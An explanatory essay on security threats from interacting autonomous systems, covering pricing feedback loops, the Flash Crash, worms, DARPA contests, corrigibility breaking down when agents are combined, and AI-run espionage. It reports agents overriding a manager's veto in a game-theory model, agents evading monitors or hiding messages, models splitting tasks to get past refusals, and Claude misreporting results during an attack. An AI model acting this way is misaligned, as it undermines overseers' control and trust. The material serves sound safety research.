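# Security Threats from Autonomous Systems That Interact: Bots, Drones, and the Digital, Physical and Political Domains

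## What are these threats, and why are they sorted into digital, physical and political?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts without a person approving each action. These systems increasingly interact. Defensive software confronts malicious software, interceptor drones chase attack drones, and detection programs find and remove automated accounts that push political messages. Some of these encounters are deliberate contests. In others, nobody intends harm, but the machines cause it by reacting to each other or by cooperating in ways their owners or the public did not want. The harm may be digital (to computer systems), physical (to people and infrastructure) or political (to public life). Twenty-six researchers sorted the threats this way in a February 2018 report, when the only publicly known AI-based cyberattacks were experiments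 by security researchers.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) includes a fictional scenario that is more relevant to interacting machines than most of the report. In it, engineers improve fuzzing, a way of finding flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs, by using neural networks to steer the search. Large corporations and parts of some Western governments become safer as a result. After a year or two, organised crime groups in eastern Europe use the same method to find dozens of new exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws) for WannaLaugh, a piece of ransomware that locks victims' data and demands payment. Up-to-date operating systems mostly resist it, but most older phones, laptops and internet-connected household devices do not. The malware settles in one such device on a Wi-Fi network and waits for other vulnerable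 machines to join. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay a ransom of 300 euros.

In the scenario, an update to several operating systems and browsers then makes ordinary computers scan for infected machines and break into them remotely to delete the malware. This ends the epidemic but leaves millions more devices permanently unusable. Around the world, the malware and the countermeasures together cause heating, ventilation, lighting and other supposedly non-critical systems to fail.

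They offered their scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might not be technically possible within five years. In *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years, a period that ends in 2028. The story is useful because it isolates a mechanism in which two sets of programs, each doing roughly what its makers built it to do, wreck bystanders' equipment, but it is not evidence that anything like this will happen.

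### Bots, agents, drones and swarms

WannaLaugh is a bot, a program that acts automatically on a network. Bots range from simple scripts to AI agents, in which an AI model plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on such agents, lists memory, web browsers, the ability to run code, connections to outside services and coordination with other agents among the components that turn a language model into an agent. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes how the risk extends from leaked information to physical harm once a model can act on its digital and physical surroundings.

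A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that a pilot flies remotely or its own software steers. A swarm is a large number of agents or drones that coordinate with one another. Swarms more or less require autonomy because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, no team of people could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in an attacking swarm. Autonomy also helps when nobody can send a system commands. Their example is Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, which worked on computers with no outside connection.

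Both sides in the WannaLaugh story act without a person approving each step, but the machines may still work out little for themselves. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) distinguishes automated from autonomous responses to cyberattacks on vehicles and factories. A response is automated if engineers programmed it in advance and it runs each time the system detects an attack. It is autonomous if the system itself generates the response and decides on it. By that standard, the story involves much automation and little autonomy. The countermeasure looks like a fixed routine and only the search for new flaws involves any learning, so machines can seriously harm each other and everyone nearby without being clever.

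The distinction matters most to people who have to predict what the machine will do. Engineers can read a fixed rule in advance and work out when it will apply, but a response the system composes on the spot may surprise them as much as it does the attacker. Hamad and Steinhorst still want autonomous responses, at least for vehicles, because a moving car may lose its connection to a remote security centre, possibly as a result of the attack, and the centre's experts sometimes need days or weeks to deal with an incident.

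### The three domains

Digital security, in the 2018 scheme, concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, meaning whether secrets stay secret, data stay correct and services stay up. The scheme's examples include a real, fully automated system built by researchers at the security firm ZeroFox. It identified individual Twitter users' interests and wrote each user a tailored message with a link. Many people clicked, and the link could have been malicious.

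Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives the invented example of a cleaning robot of the same make as those in a German ministry. It enters the underground car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots into the building and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister. It then approaches her and a hidden bomb goes off. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and get no further.

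Political security concerns a society's ability to hold truthful, free and productive discussions about public matters and to make legitimate policy. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites bots that appeared to be trying to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election. Many of these bots were very simple, or people managed them in packs. The paper calls it unclear how much such bots change people's minds, but cites evidence that they contribute significantly to the spread of fake news.

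*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) claims only that sorting threats into digital, physical and political ones gives its analysis a useful structure. Its discussion of defence suggests a better reason, which is that the people able to prevent harm differ from domain to domain. A few large companies can protect enormous numbers of computer users at once, as Google does with its spam filter. Physical attacks can happen anywhere, and in 2018 equipment to detect and stop hostile drones was so expensive that mainly airports, military bases and similar sites could justify it. Political attacks target human judgement, which the report expected to be much harder to secure against manipulation than computers are against intrusion.

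The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. A hacker can cause physical damage by breaking into software that controls machinery, and a digital or physical attack may have a political purpose. The paper's example is the 2016 hacking of the Clinton campaign. WannaLaugh appears under digital security but ends with buildings losing their heating and lighting. The labels are best treated as names for where the harm occurs, and one incident can have several.

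The 2018 definition of the political domain also leaves out relations between states, which a clash between two countries' drones could damage even if no false messages reached the public. The definition covers discussion and policy-making within a society, but the political domain has to include relations between states as well.

### How the 2018 report derived its threats

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* bases its account of how threats change on properties of AI. It calls an AI system efficient if, after training, the system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It calls a system scalable if more computing power, or more copies of the system, would let it do many more instances of the task. A face recognition program is both, since its owner can apply it to another camera for far less than an analyst's wage. AI methods also spread quickly, and other groups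 often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. As a result, more people can afford a given attack, each of them can carry it out more often, and targets once too minor to bother with become worth attacking.

A phishing attacker can send the same deceptive email to a million people and fool a tiny fraction of them, or study one victim and write a convincing personal message, which works much more often but takes skilled labour each time. Automating the research and writing weakens this trade-off between reach and quality.

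The remaining properties affect who attacks and how. Automation lets attackers stay anonymous and keeps them at a psychological distance from their victims. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that this would make some people more willing to attack and make it harder for investigators to establish who is responsible (attribution). AI can also exceed human ability at particular tasks, which makes possible attacks that no person could perform.

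AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. Somebody can alter a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software misidentifies it, though a person still sees a stop sign. If many robots run identical software and receive the same input, one such trick could make all of them fail together, which researchers now call correlated failure. The paper mentions this risk in passing.

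### Opponents and partners

Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses or compromises an AI system to undermine somebody else's security. They left to others the dangers that arise when parties who mean no harm interact, including conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons keep getting faster, though they called those dangers real and urgent. As a result, machines appear in the 2018 text mostly as instruments of people, and seldom as each other's opponents or partners. Besides WannaLaugh, there are two other exceptions. They mentioned a 2016 contest by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which rival programs attacked one another while defending themselves. They also speculated that someone might invent drones whose only job is to catch other drones, but said these might be prohibitively expensive.

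An attacker-and-victim framework misses some adversarial behaviour in ordinary traffic. Hamad and Steinhorst describe a self-driving car whose software learns to get through a jam faster by closing the gap to other vehicles, which triggers their safety routines and makes them give way. This is legal and involves no criminal, but the other cars still have to treat their neighbour as something close to an adversary. Hamad and Steinhorst conclude that in such systems adversarial behaviour no longer comes only from malicious participants.

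*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though the boundary is not always clear. It classifies such cases by what goals the agents have and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate where cooperation would have helped. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want.

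In an experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. The result shows that two systems can fail together even when each follows a good rule. It doesn't measure how often real cars will block ambulances, because the researchers chose incompatible conventions on purpose.

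Their notion of conflict covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for the others, so a lawsuit, a war and an overfished lake all count. In one study they cite, researchers tested fifteen language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture and a capacity to absorb pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. WannaLaugh seems to count too, since a phone that no longer switches on is useless to its owner and earns the criminals no ransom.

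The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted software from 2017 onward that adjusts prices using data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. In markets with two sellers, adoption raised margins over the regional wholesale price by 28%. Hammond and colleagues stress that programs may learn that collusion is profitable without any developer intending it, and that existing law may not cover such cases.

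It matters whether a failure is miscoordination, conflict or collusion, because better AI should affect them differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively, with worse results for everyone else. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures, including feedback loops between systems that keep adapting to each other and networks that spread errors.

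### A list of threats between agents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that agents which are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Its clearest evidence is an experiment by other researchers, who divided hacking tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies with them. The pair produced the requested vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The paper's current, revised version lists ten classes of threat.

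| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private data leak or change as they pass from agent to agent |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages inside ordinary-looking text |
| Exploitation | Some agents live off the computing power, data or work of others |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents combine to overwhelm a target or probe it for weaknesses |
| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker combines models with different strengths and safeguards |
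| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or subvert the systems that monitor them |
| Cascade attacks | A local failure or exploit spreads through the network |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Competing agents exhaust shared resources or escalate |
| Physical and embodied attacks | One compromised robot feeds false sensor data to a whole fleet |
| Sociotechnical threats | Seemingly independent bots manipulate people on a large scale |

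Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately include threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice, so their list is a better guide to what could happen than to what does. The list also mixes two ways of sorting. Most entries describe how machines act on each other, while the last two describe where the harm occurs and correspond roughly to the physical and political domains of 2018. "Sociotechnical" is broader than "political", since it covers damage to financial systems and public trust as well as to political debate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that other arrangements are possible and that they preferred simplicity to strict theory. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, has the same mixture, with agents that coordinate to manufacture a false consensus listed alongside robots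 whose planning errors lead to unsafe physical actions.

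## Why do machines that react to each other go wrong in ways a single machine does not?

An engineer who tests a machine on its own sees how it responds to a falling price or a suspicious login, but nothing in the test reacts to that response. When a second machine does react, the first machine's output becomes part of its own next input, a situation neither machine's engineers have tested. The two machines together can then do something nobody intended, even though each works exactly as designed.

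### Reaction loops

Suppose machine A responds to any change in machine B with a change *a* times as large, and B responds to A with a change *b* times as large. If something nudges B by one unit, A moves by *a*, B then moves by a further *ab*, and a round later by (*ab*)². The product *ab* is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each time it goes round the loop. The disturbance dies out if the loop gain is below 1, but if the gain is above 1, it grows until something outside the loop stops it.

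Even a stable loop magnifies the original nudge. The successive changes in B add up to 1/(1 − *ab*) times that nudge, so a loop gain (*ab*) of 0.5 doubles it and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The designer of A controls only *a* and cannot tell from *a* alone how the pair will behave. If *a* is 0.3, a partner with *b* at 3 gives a stable loop (0.9), while a partner with *b* at 4 gives a runaway one (1.2).

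The biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described an almost pure example of a runaway loop in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, from $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. Eisen watched the page and worked out the pricing rules of the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

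Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268 (the loop gain), so they doubled about every three rounds, which here meant every three days. Eisen saw the more expensive copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at these multipliers would bring it to within $50 of its actual peak, $23,698,655.93, which came on 18 April.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen again to $237.19 by 23 April. Two more rounds would have brought it to $217 and three to $275. Apparently somebody had corrected the price but left the rules running. Getting from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 rounds, so if the loop began near that price, it had run for about seven weeks before anyone stepped in.

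Neither pricing rule was stupid. Profnath slightly undercut its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. Both sellers lacked an upper limit on the price, which Eisen called a sanity check. Rules with a loop gain below 1, which lower the price each round, would also have failed because nothing tied the price to the book's value. If both sellers had undercut each other by the same small percentage that profnath used, the price would have halved about every 200 rounds.

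Eisen suspected that stranger things could happen with more than two sellers, and a small calculation supports him. Suppose each of three machines moves 0.6 times as far as the other two combined. Any two of them form a stable loop, with a gain of 0.36. But the three together are unstable, because if each is nudged by one unit, each responds by moving 1.2 units, and then 1.44. An engineer could test every pair, find nothing wrong, and still build a system whose movements keep growing.

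The model assumes that each machine reacts by the same factor however large the disturbance gets. Real machines run into limits such as a price cap, a flat battery or an owner who shuts them down, so the loop eventually ends. The damage it does before then depends on how long each round takes.

### Loops faster than people

Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out that the bookseller loop stayed within bounds partly because it ran only about once a day. At one round per second, the same 51 rounds would have taken less than a minute. Loops in financial markets run much faster than the booksellers' did. On 6 May 2010, in what is now known as the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within roughly half an hour.

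The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, wrote it and published their final findings on 30 September 2010. They focused on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had already fallen a long way on 6 May, and few buyers remained. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further falls. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor could have sold the contracts as one block, used a broker or managed the sale by hand. It chose a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

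High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, at first bought many of these contracts, which slowed the fall. After several minutes their programs sold to reduce their holdings, competing with the investor's program for the few remaining buyers. The fast programs then rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading.

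The hot-potato trading mattered because the selling program set its pace by trading volume. The economist Pete Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argued that this trading made the program sell faster, which probably pushed the price down further. The loop model gives a rough idea of when this becomes dangerous. If each contract the program sells sets off *k* further trades, then each contract traded in one minute leads to 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts in the next, a factor that exceeds 1 once *k* passes about 10. Nobody has measured *k* for that afternoon, so the calculation shows only that the rule was fragile. A designer who reasonably takes heavy trading as a sign that many people want to buy will be misled when most of the trading consists of programs passing each other the same contracts.

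By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 standing offers to buy remained, under 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then stopped trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price soon started to recover. Individual shares took longer to settle, and some briefly traded for a cent. The pause worked because it broke the loop. It had to be automatic, since no official could have understood the situation and acted in time. Regulators have since extended the principle with circuit breakers.

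The high-frequency traders' programs traded on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days, even while prices were collapsing. Kyle judged the traders' holdings too small to have either caused or prevented the crash. The most plausible explanation is that a very large, badly paced sale hit a weakened market, and that programs following their normal rules made the result worse. No machine was faulty, except perhaps the selling program, which did exactly what its instructions specified.

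Outsiders can also exploit predictable reactions. Eisen and his friends started to think about how to profit from prices they could forecast to the fifth digit. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a private investor's post on a personal blog, raised the question of whether a hostile country could spend $10 billion to disrupt the markets. The 2010 sale did its damage in a market that had already lost most of its buyers, so an attacker would have to wait for similar conditions or create them.

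### Correlated failure

Many automated systems stopped trading on 6 May when prices moved too sharply, as their owners had programmed them to do. One firm's withdrawal makes little difference to a market, but when many withdraw at once, sellers find nobody to trade with. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* includes the regulators' outline, which links the absurd prices of some securities to this loss of buyers and sellers. This could happen without the firms' programs reacting to one another, because they followed similar rules and received the same prices.

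This was a correlated failure, and much of the harm in such failures comes from their timing. If each of a thousand delivery robots breaks down on one day in a thousand, and the faults are independent, the operator repairs about one robot a day. If the faults all come from one flaw in the shared software, all thousand robots work for 999 days and then stop together. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but an operator with one repair van can cope only when the faults are independent.

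Correlated errors also undermine the usual remedy for unreliable machines, which is to install several and let them vote. If three systems each err 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them errs only 2.8% of the time. But if half of each system's errors come from inputs that cause all three to fail, the majority errs about 5.8% of the time, and adding more systems with the same weakness never brings the figure below 5%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a research agenda, notes that classical results on voting assume independent errors, while agents built on language models often share training data and fail in the same way. It also describes how agents can fail together when one invents a fact and later agents treat it as true.

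*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents with the same base model (the large trained model underneath them) can fail together. The evidence calls for some caution, because one of the earlier studies it reviews used older kinds of learning program and did not deliberately vary whether the programs shared a model. Such a study can show that errors coincide, but not how much of the coincidence comes from sharing a model.

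William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes two ways that copies of a model might turn harmful together. Harmful ideas may spread between agents through their messages, though he cites a study that found this easy to prevent at present. Something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, may also trigger the same behaviour in every agent that works there. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, because otherwise whatever misleads the agents may mislead the monitor too.

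However, diversity can also cause failures. In the ambulance experiment, the two language models trained on American and Indian driving conventions failed because they differed. Hamad and Steinhorst describe a similar dilemma for self-driving cars. If each car relies only on its own sensors, attackers have fewer ways in, but the cars may compete with one another for road space. If roadside sensors guide all the cars, the cars can cooperate, but an attack on the sensors would be catastrophic. They suggest that cars check whether outside information is plausible and consider treating it as malicious until proven otherwise.

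### Safe parts, unsafe groups

A group of machines can be unsafe even when each machine is safe on its own, just as a machine made of light parts can be heavy. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof that uses pairs of agents that are safe on every input when each runs alone but unsafe when they can send each other messages. A simple analogy is a program that gives a stored door code to any other program in the building, combined with a program that opens the door to anyone who supplies the code.

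The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. In principle, one can still examine a whole group as a single larger agent, but the work grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, and the three-machine example above shows that checking the pairs isn't enough.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows how agents that are corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible when combined. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, which is important for oversight. The paper starts from an older model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. It doesn't know how much the human will gain or lose from the action. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is on average at least as good as acting, because the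 human approves good actions and blocks bad ones.

People make mistakes, so the agent has to weigh the human's better information against the human's errors. In the model, the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent defers to the human when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. This range narrows as the agent becomes more confident or the human becomes less reliable, and the agent stops deferring once μ falls outside it.

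Agrawal and colleagues then put two agents under one marketing manager. Each agent controls an advertising campaign and can launch it without asking, overriding the manager's veto. The manager knows the true profit of each campaign but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a variance of 1, and β is 1. The limit for waiting is therefore 0.5, and either agent would wait if the other campaign did not exist. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the profit is 40% of the first campaign's plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

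| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once it launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03), and neither then gains by switching back to waiting. In each case, scrapping its campaign would be worse for the agent. Both therefore launch without asking, although each would have expected more if both had waited. Each launches to prevent the manager, if asked, from choosing to run only the other campaign.

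When agent 2 launches, agent 1's decision changes the total profit by only 40% of the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects that change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1's uncertainty has shrunk far more than its expected gain, so the benefit of the manager's knowledge no longer outweighs the risk of the manager's mistakes.

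Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together if their profits simply add up, because each agent's choice then has the same effect whatever the others do. But a small departure from addition can break this guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 effectively treats it as worth 0.55, and it stops waiting.

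Agrawal and colleagues conclude that safe composition is the exception, which is somewhat stronger than their example supports, because its agents start very close to the limit. Repeating the calculation with milder beliefs shows that mutual launching becomes a stable outcome only when each agent rates its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's below −0.3, so agents with moderate opinions still wait. The model also has only two agents, which choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not learn. Communication might help them agree to wait, or give them a new way to mislead each other. An earlier draft instead used the example of two nations' cyber-defence systems that each act without consulting anyone for fear that the other will act first.

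Few researchers have studied the general problem across disciplines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work connecting AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on how individually safe systems may be collectively unsafe. The count leaves out work that stays within one field, so it measures how little research on the problem connects the two.

### Did the Wikipedia bots fight?

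All this assumes that an observer can recognise a conflict between machines, which is harder than it sounds. Volunteers run bots on Wikipedia that repair links, remove vandalism and tidy formatting. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts, meaning edits that undo somebody else's change, in thirteen language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over the ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The average bot's figure was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in return, and some exchanges went on for years. The researchers took this as evidence that even simple, well-meant bots end up in pointless fights.

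The comparison with people was weak because bots make far more edits than people do and so have more chances to undo something. A deeper problem is that the overwhelming majority of the reverts were routine maintenance, and often a form of collaboration. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) found this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, where they repeated the analysis, read examples in context, and sorted the reverts by purpose using the short notes attached to edits.

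Redirects, which forward readers from one title to another, show how this happens. If editors rename an article, a bot updates the redirect to point to the new title. If the editors later restore the old title, another bot points the redirect back. The second edit undoes the first, so it counts as a revert, but both bots did their jobs and readers would want both edits.

A fight between two bots and a repair can look identical in the log. They differ in whether something outside the pair changed between the two edits. In the repair, editors had renamed the article, and the second bot was responding to that change. In a fight, nothing outside has changed, and each bot's edit is the only reason for the next one, as each bookseller's price was for the other's. The bots' loop has a gain of 1, so it neither grows nor dies out and can go on for years unnoticed. Finding such loops requires knowing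 what the machines are for and what prompted each action, and a count of clashes shows neither. A count also misses harmful cooperation, since the pricing programs at German petrol stations could raise margins without undoing each other's work.

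## What happens when software attacks software that defends itself?

The computer worms Blaster and Welchia were fighting, whereas the Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits mostly were not. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Blaster started to spread on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and it made many of the computers it reached restart again and again. Microsoft had published a patch (a correction to the faulty code) 26 days earlier, but huge numbers of owners had not installed it. A week after Blaster appeared, Welchia began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its author had set a date after which it would remove itself.

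### Helpful worms

Welchia still did a lot of damage. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, clogged the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and stopped the State Department from screening visa applicants for several hours. Most of the trouble came from the way it searched for computers to repair. Each copy sent short test messages to long series of addresses and then broke into the machines that answered. Every computer that Welchia repaired began sending these messages too, so traffic grew as the worm spread, even though fewer Blaster infections were left to remove. Welchia also used a second flaw, which let it into computers that had never had Blaster. It installed the patch without asking, so owners could not check first whether the patch would break something else.

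Researchers discovered the Hajime worm in October 2016, when another worm, Mirai, was taking over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying their factory-set passwords. Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Hajime got into the same kinds of device in the same way, then blocked the network ports Mirai used. About every ten minutes, it displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a well-meaning hacker. In April 2017, the security firm Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 devices running Hajime. Nobody found attack code in it, but its author could add new functions at any time, so the devices' owners had to rely on the author not to misuse them.

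Hajime lived only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device erased it. The factory password then let in whichever worm arrived next. If Hajime's copies probe a device *h* times a day and Mirai's probe it *m* times, at random moments, Hajime arrives first with probability *h*/(*h* + *m*). At equal rates, each worm gets half of the restarted devices, and to get nine-tenths Hajime has to probe nine times as often as Mirai. A helpful worm of this kind protects devices only while it keeps up the sort of constant probing that made Welchia harmful.

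BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, wiped insecure devices so that no worm could use them. Its creator claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, but nobody has confirmed that figure. The countermeasure in the WannaLaugh scenario, which left millions of devices permanently unusable, is therefore more plausible than it sounds.

A defensive program that the owner has chosen to install avoids some of these problems. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, proposed such programs for military vehicles and networks. Their agents would run inside the system, watch for signs of malware that had got in, plan and carry out a response, and report to people afterwards. They would have to hide from the malware and often avoid communicating with each other, because the enemy might be listening. Théron and Kott argued that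 the military should weigh any drawback of these agents against the death or destruction that an enemy could cause without them. That reasoning is sound for a vehicle under fire, but it would not excuse what Welchia did to an airline. The NATO research group behind the design expected everyday military use to be 10 to 15 years away.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had already made programs compete against each other in public, in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven computers ran for hours while their makers watched, unable to intervene. The organisers gave each computer the same newly written programs, which contained deliberate flaws and were in the compiled form that processors run and people find hard to read. Each computer had to keep its own copies running and answering normal requests.

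Each computer began by looking for flaws. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a method that treats a program's input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which value would send the program down a particular path. Fuzzing tests many inputs quickly, while symbolic execution gets past checks that a random input would almost never satisfy. Once a computer found an input that made a program misbehave, it tried to turn that input into a working attack against the other six computers. It also rewrote its own copy of the program to remove the flaw. In each of about 95 rounds, which lasted a few minutes each, the computers chose which attacks to launch and which patches to install.

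The organisers scored each program in each round by multiplying three numbers. Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if the program failed or slowed down, which made defence harder because protecting a program could slow it. Security was 2 if no rival had broken the program in that round and 1 if a rival had. The third number, for attack, rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals whose copies of the program the computer had broken. A computer with full availability that attacked nobody and whose program no rival broke earned 100 × 2 × 1, or 200 points.

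Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, so it scored nothing in that round. If a rival was exploiting the program every round, patching broke even by the second round (0 + 200 points against 100 + 100) and was ahead from the third. If nobody had found the flaw, patching lost 200 points, plus another 60 in every later round if the patch slowed the program enough to cut availability to 70. Whether to patch depended on how good the opponents were, and a computer that fixed every flaw it could would have lost to one that fixed only the flaws its rivals were about to exploit.

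Patches also revealed information, because the computers could examine the patched programs their rivals installed. A rival might copy a patch or use it to find the flaw. Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, prepared for this by having its system hide a back door in its patches.

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, although a fault stopped it from submitting new work for part of the contest. It then competed against fourteen human teams in the annual hacking competition at the DEF CON conference. It was ahead of some of them for a while but finished last, even though the organisers had adopted the simplified operating system from the machines' contest, which should have suited it.

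In DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the systems no longer attacked each other. Seven teams' systems, which relied heavily on language models, searched real open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them. In the final they found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 for each piece of code assigned for analysis.

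Those are good results for defenders, but no opponent was trying to break the software while the systems repaired it or studying their patches for clues. The contest shows that machines can find and fix flaws cheaply. It provides little evidence about who wins when an opponent runs similar machines, which anyone can now do because the finalists published their systems.

### Attacks on real targets

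In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a human operator selected the targets and set groups of instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on them. The AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, at request rates no person could match. People stepped in for a few decisions, such as approving the move from scouting to attack.

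The group targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outside researchers complained that the company had not released the technical traces needed to test it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the same ability under controlled conditions. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to get from a first foothold to control of a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.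 The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can complete a long attack when nobody resists, but an agent that sets off alarms might be stopped within the first few steps on a monitored network.

Noise is also the main weakness of the tools that criminals use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers freely available multi-agent attack programs such as ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI. A coordinating agent assigns parts of a break-in to sub-agents. These look for simple flaws, write single-use attack code and change tactics according to how the target responds. Security testers use such tools legitimately. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the tools currently sacrifice stealth for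 speed, and the traffic and code they leave behind make them easier to catch.

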